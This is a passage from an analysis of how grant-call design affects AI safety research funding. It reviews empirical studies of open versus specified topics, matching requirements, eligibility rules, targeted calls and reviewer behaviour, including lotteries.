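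Other results also suggest that the money itself mattered less than the prospect of a sale. When the Air Force raised the open award to $75,000 in one round, the effects did not change noticeably. Winning the much larger second-stage award had no detectable effect. The advantage of open awards was bigger among firms outside the aerospace and defence industry, which are more likely to have civilian customers. The theorist has no sale to hope for, and the grant has to pay for the work. A funder can therefore learn almost nothing from the 11.4-point effect about how much £400,000 would help the theorist prove a theorem.

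The audit tool is a better fit because a government body that tests AI models might want to buy it. An open call from such a body could work much as the Air Force's did, by showing investors that a serious customer is interested. But few customers can spend as much as the US military. Anduril, a weapons maker whose first government contract was an open SBIR award in 2019, had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

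The failure of the specified awards doesn't apply well to AI safety research either. The military can use SBIR technology only if it later signs a separate contract for it, so a specified award that leads to no contract has failed by the Air Force's own standard. A theorem needs no follow-up contract, so a specified call could produce exactly the theorem a funder wanted and still count as a failure in this study, where the only outcomes are sales, investments, patents and further awards. One of the Air Force's specified topics, a game-theory model of cyber attacks, is about as close as those topics come to the theory project.

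The study also measures outcomes by firm rather than by funded project. If a firm wins an award for one technology and later sells the military another, that sale counts as a success. A funder therefore can't use the study to tell whether the proposed research would have happened anyway.

The finding most likely to carry over is that the same firms did more original work when they could choose their own topic. The study scores a patent's originality by how widely its citations are spread across classes of technology. A patent scores 0 if all its citations go to one class, and 1 − 4 × (¼)² = 0.75 if they are spread evenly over four. This score is the study's closest measure of new ideas. Howell and colleagues say open topics succeeded because firms knew of uses for their technology that the military did not. That reason does not itself depend on markets, and safety funders are surely just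 as ignorant of what researchers could do for them.

But this result also fits the worry that applicants to an open call will propose whatever pays them best. Firms that applied to both programmes may have given the open topic their most sellable ideas, which would also lead to more patents and contracts. The Air Force's files could help settle this because they contain separate scores for technology and commercial potential. Researchers could check which score rose when the same firm moved from a specified topic to an open one.

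Within the specified programme, topics that attracted a wider variety of proposals led to more patents, even though the Air Force had named what it needed. Howell and colleagues note that the Department of Energy, whose SBIR awards have had strong positive effects, also uses broader topics. Both findings give some support to calls that name a problem and leave the method to applicants.

Safety funders should be more cautious about copying the Air Force's dislike of repeat winners. The Air Force wants firms to move on to ordinary military contracts, so a firm that keeps returning for research awards has usually failed by that standard. But a theorist whose work has no buyer has no equivalent contracts to move on to. If the theorist applies for a second grant, the first may have produced something worth continuing, and the funder would have to read the work to find out.

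## Studies of matching requirements

Firms did not need their own money to win the Air Force's open awards, though the Air Force later offered extra money to winners who had found other backers. Many other programmes require matching funds, and a 50% requirement would exclude the theorist. A matching offer doesn't exclude anyone, but if the budget is fixed, top-ups for applicants with backers leave less for everyone else. A funder with £2 million can pay for five £400,000 projects, but only four if two of the winners each claim a £200,000 top-up.

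Both kinds of match are hard to study because people who give up for lack of one leave no application behind.

### Israeli grants that paid for half

In the 1990s Israel's Ministry of Industry and Trade ran a grant programme much like the 50% match in the theoretical model. It paid half the approved budget of most projects, though the share ranged from 30% for improving an existing product to 66% for start-ups. If a project succeeded commercially, the firm repaid the grant through royalties of 3% to 5% of the revenue. The ministry had to fund every proposal that met its tests of technical and commercial feasibility, rather than ranking them, and it approved about 70% of applications. Firms also had to intend to export some of what they developed, so the theorist would have struggled to qualify even without the matching requirement.

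Lach (2000), in *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?*, a working paper, used surveys of about 180 to 190 manufacturing firms a year from 1990 to 1995 to find out how the grants affected firms' own research spending. If a firm gets £200,000 towards a £400,000 project that it would otherwise have dropped, as with the audit tool, its own spending rises by £200,000. If it would have done the project anyway, as with the misuse filter, its own spending falls by £200,000. Suppose a fraction q of the grant money goes to projects that would have happened anyway, and firms change nothing else. Each pound of grant then changes their own spending by

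(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.

Lach compared firms that had just started to receive grants with firms that still had none, because without a ranking there was no cutoff at which to compare narrow winners with narrow losers. He looked at how much each group's spending had changed since the year before, which removes the effects of lasting differences between firms, such as better managers, and of events that affect every firm, such as a recession. Between 1990 and 1991, the 11 newly funded firms cut their own research spending by about 27% and the 54 unfunded ones by about 18%, which suggests that the grants reduced spending by 9 percentage points. But very few firms started to receive grants in any year (only two did in 1992), and none of these yearly estimates is distinguishable from zero.

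Lach then used a model in which a firm's spending also depends on its spending and grants in the previous two years. Earlier years matter because funded projects last several years, and firms seemed to use the grant in place of their own money at first and to spend more later. In this model, a 10% larger grant raised a firm's own spending by 2.2% in the long run. The average grant was 54% of what the firm itself spent, so an extra dollar of grant led to 0.22 / 0.54, or about 41 cents, of extra company spending. For firms with more than 300 employees, the figure was 58 cents. Lach found no clear difference in the percentage response, so the figure is higher only because large firms' grants were smaller relative to their own spending.

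If every grant had caused a new project and firms had changed nothing else, the figure would have been one dollar. Lach gives two reasons why it was lower. Some of the projects would have gone ahead without a grant, and firms closed or slowed other research to make room for the funded work. If the first reason were the whole explanation, 1 − 2q would equal 0.41 and about 30% of the money would have gone to projects like the misuse filter. The surveys can't separate the two effects because they cover each firm's total spending, not its individual projects. The second reason is also plausible, since parts of Israeli industry were seriously short of scientists and engineers. In AI safety, a matched grant could likewise move a company's few theorists from one safety project to another.

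The estimates in Lach's *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* changed substantially before publication. The 2002 journal version finds that each shekel of grant led small firms to spend 11 more shekels of their own. The effect on large firms was negative but not statistically significant. Because large firms received most of the money, the average effect was only 0.23 extra shekels per shekel of grant, which was also not statistically significant.

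The two versions disagree about which firms respond more. The published one deserves more weight, and it fits the earlier argument that small firms are more likely to need the money. But matching alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of 11 to one, since a 50% match requires a firm to add only one shekel for each shekel it receives. The rest would have to be spending on other research that the firms took on as a result.

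Neither version can show which firms the matching requirement kept out, because the surveys did not record rejected applications. Firms that the ministry turned down are indistinguishable in the data from firms that never applied.

### How Finnish firms decide whether to apply

*Welfare Effects of R&D Support Policies* (Takalo, Tanayama and Toivanen, 2024) combines the records of Tekes, Finland's agency for business research grants, with data on firms that did not apply. The data cover 6,077 firms between 2000 and 2008. On average 62% of the firms did some research in a given year, but only 18% applied to Tekes.

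Tekes chose what share of each project's cost to pay, so each project had its own matching requirement. The share could be from zero to a cap of 50%, 60% or 70%, depending on the size of the firm, and successful applicants got 35% on average. Even small firms with the highest cap had to find at least 30% themselves. Tekes paid against receipts, so firms had to raise the full cost first, much as researchers in the Alignment Project do.

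In the model, a firm has an idea for a project and applies if it expects the grant to be worth more than the cost of applying. Tekes examines the proposal, learns how large its spillovers are and decides what share to pay. It chooses the share that maximises

(v − gs)R + profits,

where R is the firm's research spending, s is the share that Tekes pays and v is the spillover from each euro spent. The term g is what it costs society to raise a euro of public money, which is more than one euro. Profits include those of both the firm and its investors, before tax. Finally the firm raises money from investors and decides whether to go ahead and how much to spend. The model's equations imply that a firm that goes ahead spends

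R = PA / (k − s),

where P is the chance of success, A sets the scale of the returns and k is the cost of each euro raised from investors. If k is 1, a firm that gets a 35% grant spends 1/0.65, or about 1.5 times, what it would have spent alone.

In this model, a partial grant multiplies what the firm already wanted to spend. PA is close to zero for the theory project, so a 70% grant, which would multiply it by a little over three, would still leave almost nothing. The theorist would also have to cover any fixed costs, because the model assumes Tekes doesn't reimburse them.

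Takalo and colleagues estimate the terms of the model from what firms and Tekes did. For example, how often firms applied helps them estimate the cost of applying, and the shares Tekes chose show how it valued spillovers. They then use the model to predict the effects of other policies. Compared with no government support, the grants raise research spending by 30% to 50% among firms that do research, but have little effect on whether a firm does any. Close to 40% of firms do none, and according to the model their ideas aren't worth the cost even to society.

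The grants slightly reduce welfare once the costs of applying are counted. A 34% tax credit for all research would raise welfare by 1% but cost the government over 90% more than the grants. Application costs matter enough here to support the earlier suspicion that abolishing a matching requirement will do little if the application form stays long.

There are good reasons to think that the finding that firms outside the programme had little worth funding doesn't carry over to AI safety research. The estimate of spillovers, 58 cents per euro of research, comes from what Tekes was willing to pay, and Tekes wanted the benefits to stay in Finland, whereas nearly all the benefits of a theorem about trading agents would go abroad. The model also assumes that a project's spillovers grow in proportion to the money spent on it, which is more plausible for factories than for proofs. Finally, all the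 non-applicants are firms, so the data don't include a charity with a good idea and £30,000 in the bank.

Even for firms, Takalo and colleagues can see which ones didn't apply but have to infer what projects they would have proposed. They find that trouble raising money mattered little, but note that finance was easy to get in Finland in the boom years before 2008. Among successful applicants with available data, 38% could pledge less cash flow to a project than its planned cost. In a tighter market, some of them might have been unable to raise their share.

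### Extra money for applicants with backers

Firms applying to the Air Force for a second-stage award could ask for a match if they had raised money from private investors or another part of government since their first award. Of the 647 second-stage applicants that Howell and colleagues list from the open programme, 20.6% asked for a private match and 14.5% had one. About half of second-stage applicants won, but all of those that had raised venture capital in the year after their first award did. These may simply have been better firms, but the evaluators also used venture capital as a sign of commercial potential. So even though the match was optional, a backer could help a firm get selected and then bring it extra money.

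In the two open competitions of 2018, firms applied for first-stage awards without knowing of any match. The match was on offer in the three competitions of 2019, so comparing the two years can help show whether it attracted more private investment. Winning a first-stage award raised the chance of getting venture capital within two years by an estimated 7.8 percentage points with the match and 2.4 points without it, but neither effect is distinguishable from zero. In a model that combines the competitions, the effect is 0.9 points lower with the match, with a 95% interval from 17 points lower to 16 points higher. The data are therefore consistent with a large benefit from the match, a large harm or no effect.

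These figures come from the table in Howell and colleagues' appendix. The accompanying text gives different figures, such as 7.4 points instead of 2.4 for the competitions without a match, and may describe an earlier set of estimates.

Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital without a private match by 9.3 percentage points, and its chance of getting it with one by only 1.8. A funder may therefore be able to show investors that a firm is promising without offering them a match. The study includes only firms that applied, so it does not show whether matching kept others away. Few firms would have had a reason not to apply to the first stage, because the match was optional and came at the second.

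Some US states match federal first-stage SBIR awards with their own grants, requiring nothing from the applicant and holding no second competition. In *Approximating Exogenous Variation in R&D*, Lanahan and Feldman (2018) compared projects in Kentucky and North Carolina, which had such programmes, with projects across the border in states without one. During the recession, second-stage awards held up better in the two states than in their neighbours. The benefit was greater for firms in science and health, and for those that had won fewer SBIR awards before.

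North Carolina's grants are worth up to $50,000 each. SSTI's *NC finds success with SBIR/STTR matching grants* reports that about 60% of recipients went on to win a second-stage award, but that figure means little without knowing how the same firms would have done without the grants. SSTI also describes a more informative regression analysis, which found that projects were more likely to win a second-stage award when the state matched a larger share of their federal money.

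These programmes show that extra public money can help small research firms survive to the next competition. They can't show what happens when applicants must find matching money themselves, because the state provided it. They also cover only firms that had already won a federal award. But a safety foundation could copy the arrangement by adding money to every theory project that wins funding through a government call. Theorists wouldn't need to find a backer, but the foundation would rely entirely on the government's choice of winners.

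### The National Science Foundation's retreat

The most relevant experience for university research comes from the US National Science Foundation. Until 2004, its programmes could require universities to pay part of a project's cost, which it calls cost sharing. The National Science Board, which sets the foundation's policies, ended these requirements that year, except for a 1% contribution that Congress required on some grants until 2007.

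The National Science Board's *Investing in the Future* (2009) describes several problems with matching requirements. Some institutions could not apply because they could not afford to contribute. The rules differed between programmes for no consistent reason, and universities had to track every contribution for auditors. The board also wanted to keep money out of the judgement of scientific merit and to let universities decide for themselves where to invest. Northwestern University's *Report Says NSF Should Require Cost Sharing* also describes the concern that proposals were gaining an advantage from something other than their science.

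The change hurt programmes that depended on industry. Research centres run jointly by universities and companies had used the requirement to persuade companies to pay, and in some cases abolishing it almost eliminated companies' incentive to take part. The National Science Board therefore recommended restoring it for two such programmes and for one that builds research capacity in particular states. Congress had already required it for programmes that fund research instruments and teacher scholarships. NSF's *Implementation of the 2nd NSB Cost Sharing Report* confirms that cost sharing became mandatory in these five programmes.

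Most of these exceptions fit the matching model because someone other than the funder gets something worth paying for. A company gets research it can use, and a university keeps the instrument after the project ends. The audit tool might belong in such a programme, with auditing firms or AI developers as partners. A theorem that anyone can use for free would belong with the ordinary research grants, for which the board wanted no match.

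The board also found that companies were sometimes more willing to join a centre if they contributed through a membership fee, which they could pay after the grant had been awarded. This arrangement could suit research on multi-agent risks. The funder would choose the theorist first and collect from AI companies later, so the theorist wouldn't have to find sponsors to apply. But each company would still have a reason to let its rivals pay.

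The agency's experience with voluntary contributions shows a risk of optional matches. The agency told reviewers to ignore any money that a university offered without being asked, but applicants widely believed that such offers helped them win. The National Science Board admits that the influence was hard to remove, because reviewers have to judge whether a team has the resources to do the work. It recommended banning these offers and having applicants list the staff and equipment available to them without giving their cost.

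A funder can also impose a match without meaning to. The US government limited how much of universities' administrative costs its grants could cover, and universities had to absorb the rest. The board also heard that some programmes provided perhaps half the money needed to meet their own scientific goals, so applicants felt they had to make up the difference. A safety call that offers £200,000 for theory work that costs £400,000 effectively requires a 50% match, regardless of its formal rules.

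The board concedes that "little robust quantitative evidence is available", and the agency's budget forms did not separate required contributions from voluntary ones. The board's account of who was excluded rests mainly on public comments and on meetings with universities and other interested groups. Universities knew their own finances well but had an obvious interest in paying less. The board gives no count of projects that nobody submitted for lack of a match, so we cannot tell how many the 2004 reform brought in.

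### The case for matching

Funders argue that matching lets their budgets support more research. A 50% match nominally turns £2 million into £4 million of research, but the Israeli grants added much less. At 41 cents of extra company spending per grant dollar, £2 million of grants would produce £2.8 million of additional research. At the published average of 23 cents, they would produce about £2.5 million, or perhaps only £2 million, since the true effect could easily be zero.

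A call that paid the full cost of five theory projects could also produce £2 million of additional research, so on these figures a matched call would add at most £800,000 more.

Matching is also supposed to show commitment, but none of these studies measures whether people do better research when they have to pay for part of it. The Israeli firms had to carry out the projects they had agreed to, though Lach thinks this sometimes came at the expense of their other research. To test this properly, a funder would have to randomly vary the required share among similar winners and ask reviewers to judge the results without knowing how much each winner had paid.

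Finally, a backer's decision to contribute might give the funder information that its own reviewers lack. The Air Force evaluators evidently thought so, which was sensible because they wanted products that would sell. Venture capitalists, however, have no reason to assess a theorem's social value. A foundation that employs safety researchers might be a much better judge, and its match could be useful as a second opinion. None of these studies covers matches of that kind. Studies of matching offers to charitable donors come closer, but they mostly test whether donors give more.

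A safety funder could collect some of the missing evidence quite cheaply. It could invite short outlines from everyone without mentioning a match, then tell a randomly chosen half of the promising applicants that they must find 50% of the cost. The funder would already have the outlines of anyone who then dropped out, so it could see what sort of research it had lost. It could also ask those applicants whether they had lacked cash or a willing backer.

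## Studies of eligibility rules and targeted research topics

Many calls for business research favour small or young firms. Such firms are often short of cash, and a funder can check a firm's age far more easily than its need for money.

### Young firms and established firms

The US Department of Energy's SBIR grants are good evidence for favouring newcomers. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used the department's rankings of applicants to compare winners with losers. A first-stage grant, worth $150,000 in recent years, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital (from 10% to 19% in an earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, 2014). The grants also led to more patents and revenue.

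The effects were larger among firms short of money, and Howell doubts that the award worked by showing investors which firms were good. The money itself therefore seems to have mattered more than it did in the Air Force's open awards. *The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes* (Brown and Howell, 2018) reports much stronger effects for first-time winners and stronger effects for younger firms. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her own research for NBER, reports that the department's larger second-stage grants did very little. Almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for one, and those that did tended to be weaker.

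Austrian data suggest almost the opposite about age. In *The Behavioral Additionality of Government Research Grants*, Widmann (2023) studied 2,619 applications that 1,936 firms made to the Austrian Research Promotion Agency between 2002 and 2005. The agency's main programme accepts any research topic and firms of any age or size. Examiners give each proposal a technical score of up to 50. They usually recommend rejecting proposals that score below 23 and funding those above 25, and often leave scores of 23 to 25 to a board. A proposal with 25 points had roughly a 40% chance of approval. One with 26 was probably about as good but had a much better chance, and Widmann used this jump to estimate the grants' effects.

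Winning a grant raised a firm's chance of applying for a European patent, in the year of its grant application or the next three, by 12.4 percentage points. The average for all grant applicants was 27.8%. The increase was 21.0 points among firms more than five years old and 4.2 points among younger firms, though the latter could easily be chance. By Widmann's rough calculation, about 21% of the younger firms would have applied for a patent without a grant, compared with 19% of the older firms, so the gap is not simply due to younger firms doing well without help. The effect of a grant did not clearly differ by firm size.

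Widmann explains the pattern with a model of a firm that can either improve what it already makes or try something new and risky. If the new project fails, the firm can fall back on the improvement. Leaving aside later years, the firm tries the new project if

p(K − I) ≥ (1 − s)c,

where p is the chance of success, K is what success would earn, I is the profit from the improvement, c is the cost of the new project and s is the share that the grant pays.

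Suppose a €400,000 project has an even chance of earning €1 million, and a grant covers 25% of the cost. An old firm with an outdated product might earn only €300,000 by improving it. Success with the new project would add €700,000 to that, so an even chance of success is worth €350,000. This is less than the project's full cost but more than the €300,000 the firm would pay with the grant, so the grant changes its decision. A young firm that could easily earn €600,000 by improving its recent product turns the project down even with the grant, because the project is worth only €200,000 to it. For a start-up with no product, the project is worth €500,000, so it goes ahead with or without the grant.

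The patent results are consistent with this explanation. Grants made older firms 19 percentage points more likely to file a patent that combined technologies in an unusual way, but had no clear effect on whether they filed more conventional patents.

### Why the two programmes may differ

The Department of Energy did not ask firms to contribute their own money. The Austrian agency paid about a quarter of a project's cost, so a typical winner had to find three times as much as it received, and the agency checked that it could. A start-up able to pass that check may well have had investors who would have paid for the project anyway, and one without such investors would have struggled to win.

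Matching probably isn't the whole explanation. Widmann cites a programme in northern Italy that paid half of a project's cost and had stronger effects on smaller firms. The American and Austrian programmes also funded different industries, and few Austrian firms would have had the same access to venture capital as American ones. Levratto and Quignon (2021), in *Innovation Performance and the Signal Effect*, studied a European programme for small and medium-sized firms and, like Howell, found that younger firms responded more.

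A preference for start-ups therefore makes most sense in a call that pays the full cost. In a call that pays a quarter of the cost, it could exclude the firms whose plans a grant is most likely to change. But neither Howell nor Widmann studied an age limit. The programmes they studied admitted both old and young firms, so the results show which firms responded to a grant but not which firms would have applied under a different rule.

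A large AI company resembles the older Austrian firm because a new line of safety research has to compete with improvements to products the company already sells. A partial grant might persuade the company to take on something like the audit tool, but not the theory project.

A funder might also want to limit repeat awards because first-time winners had stronger results. Schonander (2026) criticises frequent SBIR winners on the grounds that only nine of the top earners from early-stage awards are also among the top earners from the contracts that are supposed to follow. Cohen and colleagues (2026) defend repeat awards in the military's programme, arguing that they reflect capability that firms have built up. They point out that participating firms attract more than $4 of other military funding for each SBIR dollar. Both arguments use later funding or contracts as evidence, but theory work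 rarely leads to either.

### Moving scientists to a new topic

A university scientist may meet every formal condition of a call and still work too far from its subject to apply. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls, each of which sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. NIH staff told Myers (2020, *The Elasticity of Science*) that they write these calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds. A funder of AI safety research that has no commercial market would want much the same from its calls.

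Myers measured how far each scientist would have to move by comparing the text of a call with the summaries of the scientist's earlier papers. He used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine runs to find related articles. It scores the similarity of two documents, a and b, as

Sim(a, b) = Σ wⱼ(a) × wⱼ(b), where wⱼ(x) = λⱼ(x) / √fⱼ.

The sum runs over all topics j, where fⱼ is how common topic j is across all documents and λⱼ(x) rises with the number of times document x mentions it. Multiplying the two weights puts fⱼ itself in the denominator, so, other things being equal, a shared topic that appears in one document in 10,000 counts a hundred times as much as one that appears in one in 100. Two papers are therefore much more closely related on this measure if they both mention the Zika virus than if they both mention cells.

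Myers then looked at which scientists applied to which calls, using more than 20 million scientist-call pairs. On average, a scientist had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of applying to a given call. In one version of his model, a call one standard deviation closer to the scientist's past work raised that chance by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity has roughly 100 times the effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

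Myers estimates that a scientist needs about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from past work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), which reprints the abstract of his working paper, puts this at an extra $1 million a year. The change in topic is small, roughly the difference between a dengue vaccine and a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV as the next project for a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys.

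For a larger move, Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%. Expected money is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. In a sample of 4,949 applications to targeted calls, 46.8% won and the average request was $1.87 million, so an applicant could expect about

0.468 × $1.87 million ≈ $0.87 million.

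At the same odds, the grant would have to be about $8.5 million for the expected amount to reach $4 million. Yet changes of 30% are common in the data. The scientists who make them presumably find switching topics easier than most of their colleagues do, or like the new topic more.

These dollar figures probably don't apply to AI safety. A single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas theorists who change topics have no laboratory to re-equip. The estimates may be too high even for biomedicine. If NIH chooses neglected topics, and scientists neglect them because they dislike them, then the estimates include the cost of persuading scientists to do unpopular work, as well as the cost of changing topics.

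The importance of researchers' past work is more likely to carry over to AI safety. An economist who studies price-fixing among human traders is fairly close to the theory project, perhaps closer than many machine-learning engineers. But the economist might not recognise a call written in the language of AI safety, and rewording the announcement for economists would cost almost nothing. Myers also says he knows of no grant that pays scientists simply to change subject. A funder could offer the economist a year's salary to learn about AI agents before asking for a research plan.

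Winning a targeted grant changes what scientists study, at least for a while. NIH panels review proposals by scientific field, but the money comes from institutes mostly organised by disease, each with its own budget. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of funding. Myers used these differences to compare winners with losers, and found that winners published more and that their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. Targeted calls may still be worth their higher cost, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

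### Long grants to people

Some funders choose a person and leave the topic to them. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, supports biomedical scientists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants usually support a defined project and come up for renewal sooner. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the careers of scientists under the two systems.

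The institute picks people it expects to do outstanding work, so they would probably outperform most scientists even without its help. Azoulay and his co-authors therefore compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had similarly strong records. They used those records to estimate each scientist's chance of receiving an appointment, then used the estimates to weight the comparison so that the two groups were similar. They also compared changes in each group's output over time, much as Lach did with Israeli firms. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the NIH-funded group and explored more new lines of research.

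Selection could still explain some of this. If the institute's judges can spot scientists who are about to make a breakthrough, using signs that don't appear in a publication list, those scientists' output would have risen anyway. The appointment also combines money, time, freedom and prestige, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a longer grant.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effect of grant length by offering hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms to a representative sample of American academics. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, presumably because researchers without permanent jobs have to think about the next application however long the current grant lasts. These are survey answers, and people may behave differently with real money. But if the answers are accurate, a safety funder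 that gives a young theorist three years instead of one may get more careful work but not bolder work.

### When private money replaces public money

University researchers who lose public funding may turn to companies, which can change both what they produce and who owns it. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues examined grant payments at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They identified narrow fields where federal funding fell by at least 40% in a year and later recovered, often because of congressional budget decisions unrelated to the science. They compared about 1,300 people who had relied on funding from those fields with 16,700 in fields without such a cut.

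Researchers in the affected fields lost 14% of their total funding. Their private funding rose by 29% in fields that had any, partly offsetting the federal loss. They published about 15% fewer papers, and the drop was mostly in basic research published in better journals and cited more often. Their chance of founding a high-technology company fell by about 80%, while their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled. Both are rare, with an average chance of about 0.23% a year, so even the doubled figure is below 0.5%. The extra patents also tended to be lower quality.

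Babina and colleagues found that over 40% of privately owned patents belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected if funders and owners were matched at random. The contracts they examined between companies and universities gave the sponsor broad rights to the results. Federal grants generally come with no such contract, so researchers are free to publish their results or use them to start a company.

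A safety funder should care about this even if company money pays for the same project. Suppose an AI developer funds the audit tool at a university and takes the rights to it. It could then keep the tool for its own use or refuse to license it to an auditor who wants to examine its models. The theory project is more at risk of never being done, because it is the sort of basic research that declined after the cuts. A call that requires a company to contribute could cause both problems, unless its terms guarantee that anyone can use the results.

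These effects come from cuts in funding, while a new call would add funding. Babina and colleagues found roughly the reverse pattern when federal funding rose sharply, but the evidence was less clear. Their publication data also cover only biomedicine. Computer scientists may find company money easier to get than biomedical researchers do, and AI companies may attach different conditions to it.

### Whom eligibility rules keep out

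A firms-only rule excludes university theorists and charities unless they set up a company to apply. Neither Howell nor Widmann can estimate the resulting loss, because their data contain no such applicants. Babina and colleagues observed a shift from papers to patents, which suggests that the loss could be large for basic research, but they did not study an eligibility rule.

Limiting a call to non-profits excludes the company that would have built its misuse filter anyway, but also a small firm that would build the audit tool only with a grant. The Austrian results give some idea of what funders lose by excluding firms, since grants there led established companies to attempt things they would not otherwise have tried. But those results are based on patent counts, and nobody has compared the safety research that companies and non-profits would do with the same money.

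Many calls require a host institution, such as a university, to receive the money and employ the researcher. This excludes people who work alone and makes funding harder to get for those who are between jobs or whose university has no interest in the subject. None of these studies measures the resulting loss. Babina and colleagues used university payrolls, and Azoulay and his co-authors followed academic scientists, so neither dataset would include people without an institution.

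A one-country rule excludes foreign researchers, usually so that the taxpayers who fund the research benefit from it. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, estimate that for each patent by a firm with a Department of Energy grant, other inventors produce three more because of spillovers, and that 60% of these spillovers occur in the United States. The estimate doesn't show whether a foreign team would have done better research. That matters more for the theory project than where the benefits occur, because a theorem proved in another country is just as useful at home.

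Myers's similarity measure offers an easy way to start counting these people. A funder could compare the text of a planned call with published papers, list the few hundred researchers whose work is closest, and check how many of them each rule would exclude. The list would miss anyone who has not published, and many people on it would never apply. But the funder could draw it up before settling the rules or receiving any applications.

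## Experiments on reviewers and donors

Even when a call's rules let the theorist apply, reviewers have to choose the theorist's proposal over the others. An open call leaves more to their judgement than one that specifies a problem, because they must compare proposals on different problems without knowing which problem the funder cares about most.

### Novel proposals and specialist reviewers

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The call was limited to diseases of the hormone system, but applicants could propose any approach to them. They submitted an idea of about six pages instead of a full research plan. The top 12 ideas won $2,500 each, and a second round offered $1 million in research grants.

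The school received 150 proposals. The experimenters recruited 142 of its scientists as reviewers and gave each 15 proposals at random. About a third of the reviewers had published on these diseases. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on patients, care or research. Nobody asked about commercial potential, so in this respect the competition was more like a safety call than the Air Force's was.

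A librarian assigned standard medical keywords to each proposal, and the experimenters compared these with the keywords on each reviewer's own papers. The reviewers furthest from a proposal's subject scored it 0.86 points higher than the closest reviewers, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.5. The experimenters assigned proposals to reviewers at random, so differences in proposal quality can't explain this gap. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists are harsher because they notice more flaws. If only the closest reviewers' scores had counted, the average proposal would have moved by about 32 places out of 150.

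This could hurt the theorist if one of the few experts on collusion reviews the theory proposal while generalists review the misuse filter proposal. The filter proposal would then have an advantage unrelated to its merit. A funder could correct for this by adjusting each score for how harsh the reviewer usually is and how close their expertise is to the proposal's subject.

Specialists may judge proposals more favorably when they know who is applying. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study by Li, which found that NIH committees were more likely to fund applicants who had cited a committee member's work. Those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together. AI safety is a small field, so reviewers could probably guess many of the names even if applications were anonymous.

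The experiment also found a penalty for novelty. It measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. The most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 3.9. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, and a little novelty raised scores.

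This evidence is weaker because nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random. The experimenters had to control for each proposal's subject and length and its author's record, which they could do for only 689 scores. With about 14 reviewers per proposal, those scores cover around 50 proposals. The most novel ideas may also have been worse on average. But reviewers didn't disagree more about these ideas than about others, which suggests they didn't see them as unlikely to succeed but potentially very valuable.

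An economist's proposal to apply theories of price-fixing to AI agents would count as novel by this measure because it combines subjects, so reviewers may mark it down even if an open call attracts it. The Air Force's open awards led to more original patents, but about half of the applicants won, so its reviewers had less scope to reject unusual ideas than reviewers in a call that funds one in ten applicants.

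### Lotteries above a quality bar

Some funders limit this scope by having reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough, then choosing among those by lottery. In the earlier scoring example, the theory proposal got 19 points out of 30 and lost to a misuse filter with 21. If the bar were 18, both would have the same chance. But the filter company would still win half the time, and it doesn't need the money. A lottery also doesn't help a novel proposal that reviewers mark down below the bar.

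The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded grants of up to £10,000 by lottery among applicants who pass a bar since 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that around 60% of applicants pass. About 600 people applied in each round before the lottery was introduced, and over 1,100 applied in the latest round reported.

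The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Most of the increase in awards seems to have come from the increase in applications. If their success rate relative to other applicants had not changed, they would have won about 16% of awards.

Interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) suggest a larger role for selection. The share of applications from all non-white researchers rose from 25% to 35%, and their share of awards rose from 19% to 34%. On the same calculation, the change in applicants would account for only about half of the increase in awards, raising their share to about 27%.

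Applications might have risen without a lottery, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …?*, compared the scheme with the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships before and after the change. They estimate that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Fellowships attract different people from £10,000 grants, so the comparison isn't perfect, and one of the three researchers works for the Academy. But other trends are unlikely to explain all of an effect that large.

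A safety funder would most want to know whether the lottery changed what people proposed to study. The Academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education that more ideas that "go against the stream" had won grants, but he gave no figures. The Academy has not yet measured the research the grants produced, partly because each grant can last two years. It has extended the trial to 2028 to allow time to do so.

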